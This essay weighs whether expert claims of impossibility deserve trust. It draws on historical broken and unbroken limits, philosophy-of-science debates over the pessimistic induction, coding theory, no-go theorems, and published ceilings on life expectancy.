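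The *Manchester Guardian* wrote in 1908 that it could not understand "to what practical use" anyone could put a heavier-than-air flying machine. The quotation is genuine, but it doesn't belong on a list of broken limits, because the article makes no claim about what aeroplanes could never do. Pessimists Archive's *Aeroplanes, Airships and Beta Bias*, from a website that collects old alarms about new technology, traced it to an article published a week after the Wrights had shown in public that their machine could fly. The newspaper praised the flight as a great feat of engineering but thought airships more useful, because they could hover, carry many passengers and cruise at about 650 feet, while the Wrights had reached 20 feet, where any soldier could hit them. Six years later, armies were using aeroplanes for reconnaissance. But one of the website's readers noted that airships remained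 better for long commercial flights until the late 1930s, so the newspaper's view of passenger travel was more reasonable than it looks.

Rutherford's remark comes from a speech in September 1933. He had been describing experiments in which physicists split atoms by firing protons at them. Most of the protons missed, so the experiments used more energy than they released, and he said that anyone who looked for a source of power there was talking "moonshine". He was right about protons. He was not calling nuclear chain reactions impossible, as people often say, because nobody had yet thought of one. Szilard had the idea after reading a newspaper report of the speech. In a chain reaction, each split atom releases neutrons that split further atoms, so there is no need to keep firing protons.

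Aird finds this less astonishing than the usual version, in which an expert happens to speak just before a discovery, because Rutherford's speech prompted the discovery. He also repeats two caveats from Ord's footnote, that Szilard may not have had the idea the next day and that Rutherford may have been playing down a danger he took seriously in private. If Rutherford was doing that, the case is a reason to be careful with experts' public statements, but much weaker evidence about how well they judge. One reader replied that a dismissal that leads to its own refutation is an even better example of how unpredictable technology is, and Aird partly agreed.

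In 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi replied that this was not remote if they might die of it. A forecaster who gives ten things a 10 per cent chance should expect about one of them to happen, and people will retell that one. To judge whether Fermi was a bad forecaster, we would need his other forecasts, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

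One of Aird's readers thought he judged Fermi too leniently. Fermi oversaw the first reactor within four years of giving his estimate, so most of the information he needed must have been missing when he gave it. The reader also said that a forecast worded so badly that it misleads people is little better than a wrong one. If experts privately see a 10 per cent chance of AGI but call the chance remote, nobody can tell from listening to them whether AGI is close.

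Three of these six statements, by Kelvin, Newcomb and Rutherford, denied that something could be done. Rutherford's may not have been sincere, Kelvin's best-known words may not be his, and only Newcomb set out a full argument that aeroplanes then refuted. A reader of Aird's essay gave a good reason to be cautious about concluding that the list of broken limits is mostly legend. With enough effort, one can find an excuse for almost any failed prediction, and the average expert prediction of the twentieth century was probably no more careful than these. Anyone who excludes vague, private or misquoted claims that failed should also exclude such claims that came true.

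### The same dispute in the philosophy of science

Philosophers have argued for decades about a very similar inference. Its best-known version is pessimistic about science, but an early relative was optimistic and concerned a claimed limit. In the 1890s, some French intellectuals declared science bankrupt because its theories kept being overthrown. The physiologist Charles Richet replied in 1895 with a claim that the chemists Prevost and Dumas had made in 1823. They had failed so often to isolate the colouring matter of blood, now known as haemoglobin, that they felt almost certain nobody would ever find it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Richet pointed out that forty years later scientists had isolated and analysed it. He concluded that it is unreasonable to say of any scientific question that we will never answer it.

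The philosopher Larry Laudan made the pessimistic version, known as the pessimistic induction, famous. In 1981 he listed about a dozen theories that once worked well but that scientists now consider false. One explained burning by a substance called phlogiston, and another explained heat by a fluid called caloric. He wrote that for every successful past theory we still accept, he could find half a dozen that we don't. Many readers took him to mean that today's successful theories are probably false too. Replacing "theory" with "claimed limit" and "false" with "broken" gives the argument for discounting limits.

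Laudan's ratio of six to one corresponds to a q of 86 per cent, but he did not count anything to get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear where the figure comes from, or even how one would count theories. It adds that a general argument from past failures leaves out any evidence that supports a particular theory today. A base rate for claimed limits likewise leaves out the grounds for each claim.

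Lewis (2001), in *Why the pessimistic induction is a fallacy*, argued that the induction fails even if Laudan's history is correct. The objection treats success as a test for truth and resembles a well-known problem with medical tests. Suppose a past century had 550 theories, 10 true and 540 false, and that 90 per cent of the true ones succeeded but only 10 per cent of the false ones did. Then 9 true theories and 54 false ones succeeded, or six false for every true one. Success was still a good test for truth, and false theories dominated the list only because there were so many of them to begin with. If half of today's theories are true, the same test would be right about 90 per cent of the successful ones.

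Much depends on those 486 false theories that never succeeded, and Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, doubts that anyone could say which they are. The test would look better or worse depending on whether we counted only the proposals of eminent scientists or everything that appeared in a journal. Anyone who wants a base rate for claimed limits has the same difficulty. "Experts" might mean three authorities in a field or everybody with a degree in it, and a remark over dinner might or might not count as a claim.

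Marc Lange raised another objection in 2002, which he called the turnover fallacy. In Saatsi's version, you join a company's board of ten directors and learn that its membership has changed 240 times in ten years. This doesn't show that most of the board will be gone within a year, because nine directors may have stayed the whole time while the tenth seat changed hands 240 times. Likewise, a long list of discarded theories might come from a few unstable areas of science, while most theories that scientists hold at any one time are secure. To show that most of today's theories are in danger, one would need to know that at most times in the past, most accepted theories were false.

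Saatsi replies that this objection misunderstands Laudan's aim, which was to show that success isn't a reliable sign of truth. For that purpose, it doesn't matter which theories scientists will replace next. This is a fair defence of Laudan, but it doesn't help people who argue from broken limits, because they want to predict what will happen next. Suppose ten fields each have one claimed limit standing today. Nine of them have never had another. In the tenth, experts have announced a new limit every time somebody broke the last one, 24 times so far. Of the 34 limits claimed in total, 24, or 71 per cent, were broken. But someone who picks one of the ten standing limits at random has only a one in ten chance of picking the field where limits keep breaking.

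### Drawing theories at random

In *The pessimistic induction* (2013), the philosopher Moti Mizrahi tried to replace the famous examples with a random sample. He searched for the word "theory" in four Oxford reference works: dictionaries of biology, chemistry and physics, and a companion to the history of modern science. The search gave 124 instances, and he used a random number generator to pick 40. Scientists had abandoned 15 per cent of the theories in that sample. Adding those still under debate brought the figure to 27 per cent, well below Laudan's 86 per cent.

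When another philosopher of science, K. Brad Wray, called this work preliminary, Mizrahi drew a second sample, this time of 40 entries from 1,046 dictionary and encyclopaedia entries about theories and the things that exist according to them, such as electrons or enzymes. Mizrahi's *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories* reports that 32 of the 40 were accepted, 5 were debated and 3 were abandoned, namely the ether, absolute space and an old theory of how embryos develop. Finding three abandoned entries in a sample of 40 is consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

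Chance is probably a smaller problem than biased sources. The blog post *A few thoughts on Moti Mizrahi's "The Pessimistic Induction"* (2015) praised Mizrahi for collecting data but pointed out that three of the four books in the first study describe current science. Their editors have little reason to include abandoned theories. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries include phlogiston and caloric, but those are among the most famous abandoned theories, and less famous ones could still be missing. In terms of the retelling formula, Laudan's source favours failed theories, while Mizrahi's favours surviving ones. Neither 86 nor 15 per cent is a base rate, but if each source is biased in the expected direction, the true figure lies between them.

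Mizrahi also compared Laudan's dozen abandoned ideas with 32 current ones found in 50 search results from recent biology journals. This comparison shows very little, because recent articles naturally discuss what scientists believe now, and the length of Laudan's list depends on how many examples he chose to include.

The age of the examples is a problem for both sides. Mizrahi cites a calculation by Ludwig Fahrbach that every theory on Laudan's list was abandoned more than a century ago, when scientists had done only about 5 per cent of all the scientific work done so far. That makes the list a poor guide to modern science. But according to the blog post on Mizrahi's first study, recent theories have also had less time to run into contrary evidence, so a sample full of them will overstate how well theories survive. Counting a limit claimed last year as one that held would produce the same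 error, because there has been hardly any time to break it.

Mizrahi made the same charge of selection against Kyle Stanford, who also relies on historical cases in his argument about theories that nobody has conceived yet. In *Historical Inductions*, Mizrahi compares picking such cases with citing a few healthy smokers to dispute that smoking causes cancer. He also disputes one of the cases. Stanford had used Darwin's theory of heredity to show that scientists overlook good alternatives, but Gregor Mendel presented his experiments on inheritance in 1865, three years before Darwin published that theory. Someone had therefore already conceived an alternative, which weakens the example as evidence about scientists in general. But almost nobody took notice of Mendel until 1900, so anyone who relied on experts in 1868 would still have been unlikely to hear of his alternative.

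Even a random sample of past theories would have a further problem. Ruhmkorff points out in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions* that theories about the same question are not independent. If Agatha Christie's detective Poirot finds that the first five suspects have alibis, he suspects the remaining ones more, rather than concluding that nobody did it. Similarly, each discarded theory may leave fewer candidates and make the next one more likely to be true.

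The same can happen with claimed limits. If there is a true maximum and experts keep naming figures that are too low, each broken limit brings the next one closer to the truth. But a long run of mistakes may also mean that the experts are looking in the wrong place. Ruhmkorff illustrates this with an urn that should contain 99 white balls and one red ball, which represents the true theory. There is a 10 per cent chance that the red ball is missing. After 10 white balls have been drawn, that chance rises only to 11 per cent. It is 18 per cent after 50 white balls, 53 per cent after 90 and 92 per cent after 99. Even then, the last ball has about an 8 per cent chance of being red, compared with under 1 per cent for the first ball drawn. A run of failures can therefore make the next attempt more likely to succeed while also making us doubt that any attempt will.

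Ruhmkorff thinks that arguments from past failures are more promising within one field or method, such as a certain kind of medical research, than across all of science. That is a reason to look for records of claimed limits field by field.

### Selection in the other direction

So far the objection has assumed that people retell broken limits more often than limits that held. That is plausible for famous limits, but most claimed limits were never famous. An engineer says that a part can't be made any lighter, a colleague makes it lighter the next year, and nobody writes an article about it. Such cases lower the average rate at which people retell broken limits, perhaps by a lot.

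Imagine 1,000 claimed limits, of which 400 were broken. Twenty of the broken limits were dramatic, and people retell half of those. The other 380 were minor, and people retell about 1 per cent, or 4. Of the 600 limits that held, people retell 5 per cent, or 30. Broken limits then make up 14 of the 44 retold cases, or 32 per cent. The true share is 40 per cent, so the retold cases make experts look more accurate than they were.

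Broken limits also disappear from the record because people lose interest in them. *Discarded theories* (2019), by Wray, argues that scientists often drop a theory because they have moved on to questions it was never meant to answer. Nobody today would record that a steam locomotive had exceeded a predicted top speed. By the same reasoning, some old limits appear to have held only because nobody kept trying to break them, and these count as unresolved.

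Collections of failed predictions leave out limits that became laws, such as the conservation of energy. A physics textbook teaches these laws but usually omits the claims of impossibility that failed, so a student may conclude that physicists are nearly always right when they call something impossible. The direction of the bias therefore depends on where a person learned the examples.

This weakens the objection as an argument that claimed limits deserve trust. If we don't know the retelling rates, we can't say whether the base rate is low or high. To find out, we need a list that somebody drew up before the outcomes were known, such as a survey or a series of official forecasts. Whoever compiled it couldn't have favoured the claims that later failed or the ones that held. If the whole list survives, the two retelling rates are equal, and the share of broken limits on the list is the base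 rate for claims of that kind.

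## The view that a limit should be judged by its grounds

Even a complete list of claimed limits could give a misleading base rate. Suppose 50 of the limits were guesses, of which 40 broke, and 50 followed from well-tested physical laws, of which one broke. The base rate would be 41 per cent, a poor estimate for a new limit of either kind, because 80 per cent of the guesses broke and only 2 per cent of the limits that followed from physics did.

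People who take the third position therefore want to sort claimed limits by their grounds before counting them. Different grounds fail in different ways.

| Grounds | Example | What would break the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Round electron lenses always blur the image | A lens that does not meet the theorem's conditions |
| Tested physical law | No machine puts out more energy than it takes in | An exception to the law |
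| Engineering assumption | Engines are too heavy for aeroplanes | A lighter engine |
| Trend | AI progress will slow as developers run out of text | A new source of data, or a way to need less |
| No known method | Nobody will learn what the stars are made of | One good idea |

*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) sorts the limits on computers in a similar way. Some are fundamental, such as the speed of light, and apply to every computer. Others come from a material, a device such as a transistor, a circuit, or a whole system with its software. A better transistor can remove a limit that came from the old one, but it can't make light travel faster. Even a limit that Markov classed as fundamental can be broken, since he included Abbe's diffraction limit, which chipmakers had already got past when he wrote.

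Markov also asked how close real machines come to each limit. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.85 × 10⁻²¹ joules, a limit Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. If a chip has a billion logic gates and each erases a bit three billion times a second, the minimum power is less than a hundredth of a watt. Chips in 2014 used up to 100 watts. Even if a limit this loose is completely secure, it doesn't help an engineer predict where progress will stop.

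Markov found few limits that were reasonably tight. One of them limits how much time a computer can save by sharing a calculation among many processors. Signals have a finite speed, so in t steps a processor can use results only from processors within a distance proportional to t. That region has room for about t³ processors, each doing at most t steps, for a total of about t⁴ steps. A calculation that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least roughly 1,000 steps, however many processors share it. On a flat chip, which has room for only about t² processors, the minimum is roughly 10,000. This reasoning also applies to processors that nobody has designed yet.

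The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder doubts that anyone can be certain a limit is fundamental. *At the Frontier of Knowledge* (Hossenfelder, 2010) distinguishes three reasons for thinking that progress is impossible: a proof, a practical argument and a long lack of success. One practical argument concerns gravitons, the particles that may carry gravity. Even a detector the size of Jupiter could not catch one in the lifetime of the universe, and improving the detector would make it collapse into a black hole. But all such arguments depend on theories that experiments can support but never finally verify, and "no proof is ever better than its assumptions". This is true of both the impossibility of perpetual motion and Comte's claim about the stars, so it doesn't help us choose between them, and we still need to know which assumptions are more likely to fail.

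### Limits missing from the usual lists

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or solutions to three ancient problems: squaring a circle, trisecting an angle and doubling a cube using only a ruler and compasses.

The Academy drew up its short list of claimed limits before anyone knew whether they would hold. Pierre Wantzel didn't prove two of the three geometrical problems insoluble until 1837, and Ferdinand von Lindemann proved the third insoluble in 1882. Physicists formulated the general law of conservation of energy only in the 1840s. All four claims have held, but the Academy chose problems that looked hopeless, so the list can't give a base rate for expert claims in general.

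Inventors kept trying to build perpetual-motion machines. In 2006 the Irish company Steorn advertised for scientists to test a device it said produced free energy, and in 2009 the jury it appointed reported that the company had not shown this. Such attempts hardly test the law, because few of the inventors were competent physicists and some were frauds.

Physicists themselves found a more serious challenge to the conservation of energy. In a kind of radioactivity called beta decay, the electrons carried away less energy than the atoms had lost, and around 1930 Niels Bohr was ready to give up exact conservation. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the rest. Experimenters detected this particle, the neutrino, in 1956.

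Neutrinos later seemed to break another limit, the speed of light. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 km away, had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have. Light takes about 2.4 thousandths of a second to cover that distance, so the neutrinos appeared to be faster than light by 25 parts in a million, a difference far too large to be a statistical accident.

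There was already evidence against OPERA's measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light. In 1987 neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth within hours of its light. If they had been faster than light by the proportion OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years early. The comparison wasn't conclusive, because those neutrinos had much less energy. In early 2012 the OPERA team found a badly connected optical cable that had delayed a timing signal, and a clock running at slightly the wrong rate. Another experiment in the same laboratory didn't find neutrinos travelling faster than light, and OPERA's corrected measurement agreed.

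In September 2011 nobody knew about the cable, but many physicists already expected to find some such error. Their expectation was reasonable because a single new measurement disagreed with a law that had passed a century of tests. Someone who doubted every claimed limit equally would have taken OPERA's result much more seriously.

### Channel capacity and the cutoff rate

Communications engineers had two limits on how fast they could send data, and only one of them held. Noise corrupts some of what any radio link or telephone line carries. To deal with this, the sender adds extra symbols according to a fixed scheme, called a code, and the receiver uses them to correct errors. In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon showed that every such channel has a capacity. Below that rate, suitable codes can make errors as rare as anyone likes, and above it no code can. For the standard kind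 of random noise, the capacity in bits per second is

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the bandwidth in hertz and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times stronger than the noise can carry about 30,000 bits per second.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not show how to build a practical one. The obvious way to decode is to compare the received signal with every possible message, and there are about 10³⁰ possible messages of just 100 bits.

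Sequential decoding was an early way to avoid this. The possible messages form a tree, in which each new bit determines the next branch. The decoder follows the path that best matches the signal, and goes back to try another branch when the match becomes poor. The Pioneer 9 space probe used this method in the late 1960s.

*On the Origin of Polar Coding* (Arıkan, 2015) explains that the method works well only below a certain speed, called the cutoff rate, R₀. Below it, the average work per bit stays constant. At a higher rate R, the number of wrong paths the decoder tries grows roughly as 2 to the power N(R − R₀), where N is the number of symbols sent. At 0.1 bits per symbol above the cutoff, that means about 1,000 wrong paths for 100 symbols and about a million for 200.

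If a channel flips each bit with probability p, its capacity and cutoff rate are

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

R₀ = 1 − log₂(1 + 2√(p(1 − p)))

When one bit in ten arrives wrong, C is about 0.53 and R₀ is about 0.32. A thousand transmitted bits can then carry up to 531 bits of message, but the average computation a sequential decoder needs rises sharply beyond about 322.

Many engineers came to treat the cutoff rate as the practical limit. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which exceeded it. The sender encodes the message twice, the second time with its bits in a different order. The receiver has a decoder for each version, and the two decoders repeatedly exchange estimates of how likely each bit is to be a 1. Each exchange takes a fixed amount of work, whereas a search can become unmanageably long. According to *Channel Coding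 Toward 6G* (2024), these were the first codes to come near Shannon's limit in practice with modest decoding effort, and 3G and 4G mobile networks adopted them.

Engineers measure the distance from capacity in decibels (dB). Ten decibels is a factor of ten in power, and three is about a factor of two. The table shows how much energy each message bit needs, relative to the noise, when half of the transmitted bits are redundant. The last row shows transmission without a code for comparison.

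| | Energy per message bit, relative to noise | Multiple of Shannon's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon's limit | 0 dB | 1 |
| Turbo code of 1993 | 0.7 dB | 1.2 |
| Cutoff rate, for two-level signals | 2.5 dB | 1.8 |
| No code | 9.6 dB | 9.1 |

The figures for the turbo code and for no code are both for an error rate of one wrong bit in 100,000. Sending without a code fits twice as many message bits into a given bandwidth as the turbo code does, and Shannon's limit at that higher rate is 1.76 dB. In *Channel Coding*, Costello and Forney (2006) therefore put the gap that coding could close without extra bandwidth at about 7.8 dB.

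Shannon's limit was safe because it covers every code and decoder, including those nobody had invented. Engineers can send data faster by using more power or bandwidth, but the formula already includes both. The cutoff rate also comes from a theorem, but one about sequential decoding. It would limit practical communication in general only if no other practical decoder could do better, and nobody had proved that. Robert Gallager had invented a suitable family of codes in the 1960s, but engineers did not realise how close to capacity those codes could come until the mid-1990s.

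Engineers could have known much earlier that the cutoff rate was a weak limit. In 1965 Mark Pinsker showed that a bank of sequential decoders, combined with another code, could come as close to capacity as desired while the work per bit stayed constant, though too large for practical use. James Massey later found a simpler example, a channel that carries four different symbols and loses half of those sent. Its capacity is 1 bit per symbol and its cutoff rate is log₂(4/2.5), or about 0.68. If the symbols are labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one decoder handles the first digits and another the second, the capacity is still 1, but the two cutoff rates add up to 2 log₂(2/1.5), or about 0.83. Relabelling the symbols doesn't change the channel, so the cutoff rate can't have been a limit of the channel.

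### Theorems with unlisted assumptions

In physics, a no-go theorem is a proof that something can't be done. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines it as a formal argument that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions, so that at least one assumption must be given up, though the proof doesn't show which.

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, argues that physicists have often responded to no-go theorems by giving up the wrong thing. A no-go theorem combines a goal, some physical assumptions, a mathematical way to represent them, and a theory or model for the proof. When these conflict, physicists tend to abandon the goal, because everything else looks like established science. But experiments rarely show that only one kind of mathematics would work, so Dardashti thinks physicists should question the mathematics more than they do.

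His main example concerns two kinds of symmetry. One involves space and time, as when the laws of physics stay the same after a rotation, and the other relates different types of particle, such as protons and neutrons. Physicists in the 1960s hoped to merge the two, but in 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that they could only exist side by side. Coleman and Mandula listed five conditions, described one of them as "both technical and ugly", and hoped that others would weaken or remove it. After the proof, most work on merging the symmetries stopped.

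Within seven years, three groups had merged them in what physicists now call supersymmetry. None of the groups had set out to get round the theorem, and their first papers didn't mention it. Coleman and Mandula had assumed that a structure called a Lie algebra must describe the symmetries. The new theories left the ugly condition unchanged but used a more general structure, which had been in the mathematical literature since the mid-1950s.

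Experimenters have not found the particles that supersymmetry predicts. Still, Coleman and Mandula's claim was about which theories are possible, so a consistent theory was enough to bypass it.

Dardashti concludes that no-go theorems are best seen at first as "go theorems", because they show researchers which assumptions to try changing. He adds three more theorems that physicists later got round. All his examples are broken limits, but his analysis doesn't depend on how many there are. It shows that there can be a way round a limit even when its proof is valid, but not how likely anyone is to find one.

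It also matters which goal a theorem rules out. Cuffaro (2015), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, notes that some famous results restrict how we can explain quantum experiments but don't bear on whether we can build an ordinary machine that reproduces the experiments' statistics.

### Von Neumann's proof

Quantum mechanics usually gives only the probability of each result of a measurement. Some physicists suspected that the theory was incomplete and that further facts, called hidden variables, fix each result in advance. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published a proof that many people took to rule this out. Two physicists still called the proof "rather decisive" in 1963.

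*Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) explains that the problem was one of von Neumann's four assumptions. He assumed that the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, even for two quantities that nobody can measure together. For example, measuring an electron's spin in any direction gives either 1 or −1, in suitable units. Let X and Y be the spins in two perpendicular directions. In quantum mechanics, X + Y is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them, so measuring it gives about 1.41 or −1.41.

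The averages add up. If the spin points in the first direction, X averages 1, Y averages 0 and X + Y averages 1. But if hidden variables fix every result, each quantity has a definite value, which is also its average. Von Neumann's assumption then requires X + Y to be 2, 0 or −2, although a measurement can give only 1.41 or −1.41. This contradiction seems to rule out hidden variables.

However, measuring the spin along the diagonal takes a separate experiment. Its result in a single case need not be the sum of two other results that nobody could have obtained together. A hidden-variable theory needs to satisfy the rule only on average, over many electrons.

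The German philosopher Grete Hermann pointed this out in 1935. She wrote that without the assumption, "the proof of indeterminism collapses". According to *Hidden Variables* (2024), her work remained largely unknown, and physicists generally accepted the proof until David Bohm published a theory with hidden variables in 1952. Louis de Broglie had proposed a version of that theory in 1927, five years before von Neumann's book. In 1966 John Bell, who didn't know about Hermann's work, made the same criticism, and physicists took notice.

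Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, thinks this history is unfair. In his reading, von Neumann claimed only that a theory with hidden variables must have a fundamentally different structure from quantum mechanics, which Bohm's theory has. Mermin and Schack reply that ordinary quantum mechanics can still be correct if the faulty assumption fails for the hidden variables, whereas von Neumann wrote that it "would have to be objectively false". If Dieks is right, von Neumann's claim was correct and only a careless retelling of it was refuted. Either way, physicists who believed that hidden variables were impossible were wrong.

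Bell also published a narrower theorem in 1964. It implies that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if its hidden variables have only local effects, which never spread faster than light. Experiments have since confirmed the relevant predictions. Bohm's theory is consistent with Bell's theorem because its hidden variables can affect distant particles instantly.

Judging a limit by its grounds works only if somebody checks the grounds. Hermann showed that a careful reader could find the gap within three years. But an outsider in 1940 would probably have asked a few leading physicists, heard that there was a proof, and put the claim in the safest category.

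### The argument against two-dimensional crystals

In the case of graphene, the theory was correct but didn't forbid what people thought it did. In the 1930s Rudolf Peierls and Lev Landau argued that heat would destroy the regular order of any crystal only one atom thick. Heat makes atoms move about. In an ordinary crystal, the typical distance an atom strays from its proper place doesn't depend on the size of the crystal. In a flat sheet, long, slow waves push atoms further out of place as the sheet gets larger. The average squared displacement grows in proportion to

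T ln(L/a)

where T is the temperature, L the width of the sheet and a the spacing between atoms. In an infinite sheet the displacement has no limit, so the order can't survive. David Mermin, who later wrote about von Neumann's mistake, gave a rigorous version of the argument in 1968. Experiments seemed to agree with it, since very thin films of many materials broke up into islands.

But logarithms grow slowly. With atoms 0.25 nm apart, ln(L/a) is about 10.6 for a flake 10 micrometres wide and about 22 for a sheet a metre wide. The larger sheet is 100,000 times as wide, but its average squared displacement is only about twice as large. Strong bonds between carbon atoms keep the displacement small in both. Geim and Novoselov's flakes also rested on a solid surface, while the argument was about free sheets.

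Someone reading the proof in 1968 could have seen that it was about infinite sheets and, since every real flake is finite, concluded that the theorem did not forbid graphene. This would not have shown that anyone could make graphene. The failures with thin films were a fair reason for doubt, but the theorem made that doubt look much better founded than it was.

### Grading limits before they break

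Critics can object that the grounds for a limit are easy to judge in hindsight. Someone who knows the outcome can find the failed assumption and call the grounds weak if the limit broke, or call them strong if it held. If people grade limits only after they know the outcomes, no record of broken limits could count against the method. Markov's paper is open to this suspicion because he lists Abbe's limit as fundamental but, after describing how chipmakers got past it, jokes that "some limits are formulated to be broken".

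Defenders can reply that people can list a claim's assumptions in advance, and sometimes have. Scherzer described ways around his own theorem fifty years before one of them produced a better microscope. Pinsker showed how to exceed the cutoff rate in theory 28 years before turbo codes did so in practice, and Hermann found the gap in von Neumann's proof 17 years before Bohm's theory.

Coleman and Mandula's theorem is a harder case for this reply. They listed the theorem's conditions and said which one they liked least, but it didn't rule out supersymmetry, because it also depended on an assumption they hadn't listed. Anyone who grades a limit should therefore allow for assumptions that nobody has noticed. Suppose a claim depends on five listed assumptions, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. If there is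 also a 10 per cent chance that the claim depends on a false assumption nobody has listed, the chance that the claim holds falls to about 70 per cent.

The 10 per cent has to come from how often similar claims have failed for unexpected reasons, because examining the claim won't help when nobody has noticed the assumption. People who judge limits by their grounds therefore still need base rates, but only to estimate the risk from unnoticed assumptions.

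People who hold this view can also test their method. For unresolved claims, they would write down what each claim assumes, which methods it covers and how likely it is to break, and then wait to see which ones break. For old claims, they would have to grade the original arguments without knowing what happened next, which is possible only if the claims are obscure. If the limits they rate as secure break as often as the rest, the method doesn't work.

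## Predicted ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy usually means the average age people would reach if the death rate at every age stayed as it is in a given year. Since the 1920s, population experts have published ceilings on it, usually as a number of years in a book or article with a known publication date. Governments regularly publish new life expectancies, so anyone can check whether a ceiling has been exceeded. Ceilings that have held are nearly as easy to find as those that have been exceeded.

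### The ceilings that fell

*Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) is the best-known comparison of published ceilings with the highest life expectancy of women in any country. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it by 2002, at almost 85. A straight line fits the record over this period very closely, rising by 0.243 years, or almost three months, per year.

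Experts kept expecting life expectancy to stop rising. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate each age group could reach, given the knowledge of his time and without "radical innovations". From these rates he calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years for both men and women, when the American figure was about 57. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Māori women had already passed that limit in 1921, with a life expectancy of 65.93 years.

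Oeppen and Vaupel report that the ceilings published from Dublin's in 1928 to one by the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues in 1990 were all broken, on average five years after publication. Record life expectancy rises by 0.243 years per year, or only about 1.2 years in that time. Someone who sets a ceiling so close to the current record is predicting that a trend of many decades will stop almost at once.

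Critics noticed that the arguments for the ceilings were weak. The demographer John Wilmoth's *In Search of Limits* (1997) examined several of them. One came from James Fries, who in 1980 plotted the average age at death that Americans could expect at birth and at various later ages. The figure for newborns was rising fastest, so he extended the lines until they met, at about 85 years in 2045, and took that age as the limit. Wilmoth asked why lines that had been rising separately should all flatten when they met. They could just as well bend towards each other and never meet.

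Other researchers imagined a world without deaths from outside causes, such as infections and accidents, and treated the remaining deaths as unavoidable. Wilmoth objected that the two kinds of death are hard to separate, because a weak old person is more likely to die of an infection or an accident. Death rates from the supposedly unavoidable causes also varied widely between countries and periods.

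A calculation like Dublin's can be useful if it isn't treated as a limit. In *Les plus faibles mortalités*, Vallin and Meslé (2008) calculated the life expectancy of an imaginary population with the world's lowest death rate for every age and cause of death. They repeated this for each year from 1950 to see how the result changed, and said they were not estimating a biological limit.

### Which ceilings counted

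Oeppen and Vaupel don't explain how they searched for ceilings, and a search for failed predictions would have produced a similar list. They included some recent ceilings that still stood in 2002, so they weren't collecting only failures, but their five-year average leaves those ceilings out. If five ceilings fell after five years each and two others have stood for ten years so far, the average for all seven is already more than six years, and it will keep growing until the last two fall.

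They also compared the ceilings with the life expectancy of women, who lived about six years longer than men in the record figures. An average for both sexes would be about three years lower. If life expectancy rises by a quarter of a year per year, women's life expectancy passes a given age roughly 12 years before the combined average does. For a ceiling meant to cover everyone, the choice of comparison can therefore change the date it is broken by more than a decade.

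Even Dublin's failure is less clear than it looks. *Will half of the 2000 birth cohort reach 100?*, a 2021 conference paper by Spijker, Kashnitsky and colleagues, leaves out the early New Zealand figures because they describe a small population of immigrants who were unusually healthy and well off. These settlers showed that a group of people could average more than 64.75 years, but not that an ordinary country could do so in the 1920s. Many countries later exceeded that figure.

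### The slowdown

Vallin and Meslé (2009) also challenged the straight line. In *The Segmented Trend Line of Highest Life Expectancies*, they added more data and concluded that the line should be divided into segments with different slopes. Spijker and colleagues updated the segments. In their tentative results, record life expectancy for women rose by 0.31 years per year from 1870 to 1960, by 0.23 from 1960 to 2009, and by 0.15 from 2009 to 2019.

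Progress slowed partly because earlier generations had already made the easiest gains. Preventing a baby's death adds a whole lifetime, while curing a disease in someone aged 85 adds a few years. In 1950, 26 of every thousand babies in Switzerland still died. If all of them had lived to 80, Swiss life expectancy would have risen by about two years (0.026 × 80), but a country can make that gain only once. After that, life expectancy can keep rising at the same rate only if death rates among old people fall much faster than before.

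In 2024 Olshansky and colleagues examined life expectancy from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, together with Hong Kong and the United States. According to Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*, improvement slowed everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong, which had made most of their large gains only in the past 25 years. Even in Hong Kong, which had the longest-lived population, the researchers expected only 12.8 per cent of girls and 4.4 per cent of boys born in 2019 to reach 100.

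Olshansky's team also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising by about three years per decade, as it did for most of the twentieth century, about one in five Japanese women would live past 120 and 6 per cent would reach 150. Olshansky hoped readers would find this ridiculous. But such figures depend on the spread of ages at death as well as the average, so an absurd result could mean that the assumed spread is wrong.

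The headline in Scientific American goes further than these findings, since life expectancy can rise more slowly without having reached a limit. Spijker and colleagues saw no evidence of a limit to record life expectancy, which would reach 99.4 years by 2100 even if it rose by only 0.15 years per year. They also gave a reason to be wary of such projections. Extending the trend for Japan's best region in the same way gave 98.7 years in 2100, which is impossible if that region is supposed to stay ahead of the best country.

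William Mair, who studies the biology of ageing, replied to Olshansky's team in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024). He agreed that medicine had not slowed ageing between 1990 and 2019, but pointed out that no treatments meant to slow it were in use. We therefore can't judge from past data whether such a treatment would work, so this part of the predicted ceiling remains unresolved.

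### Following people born in the same year

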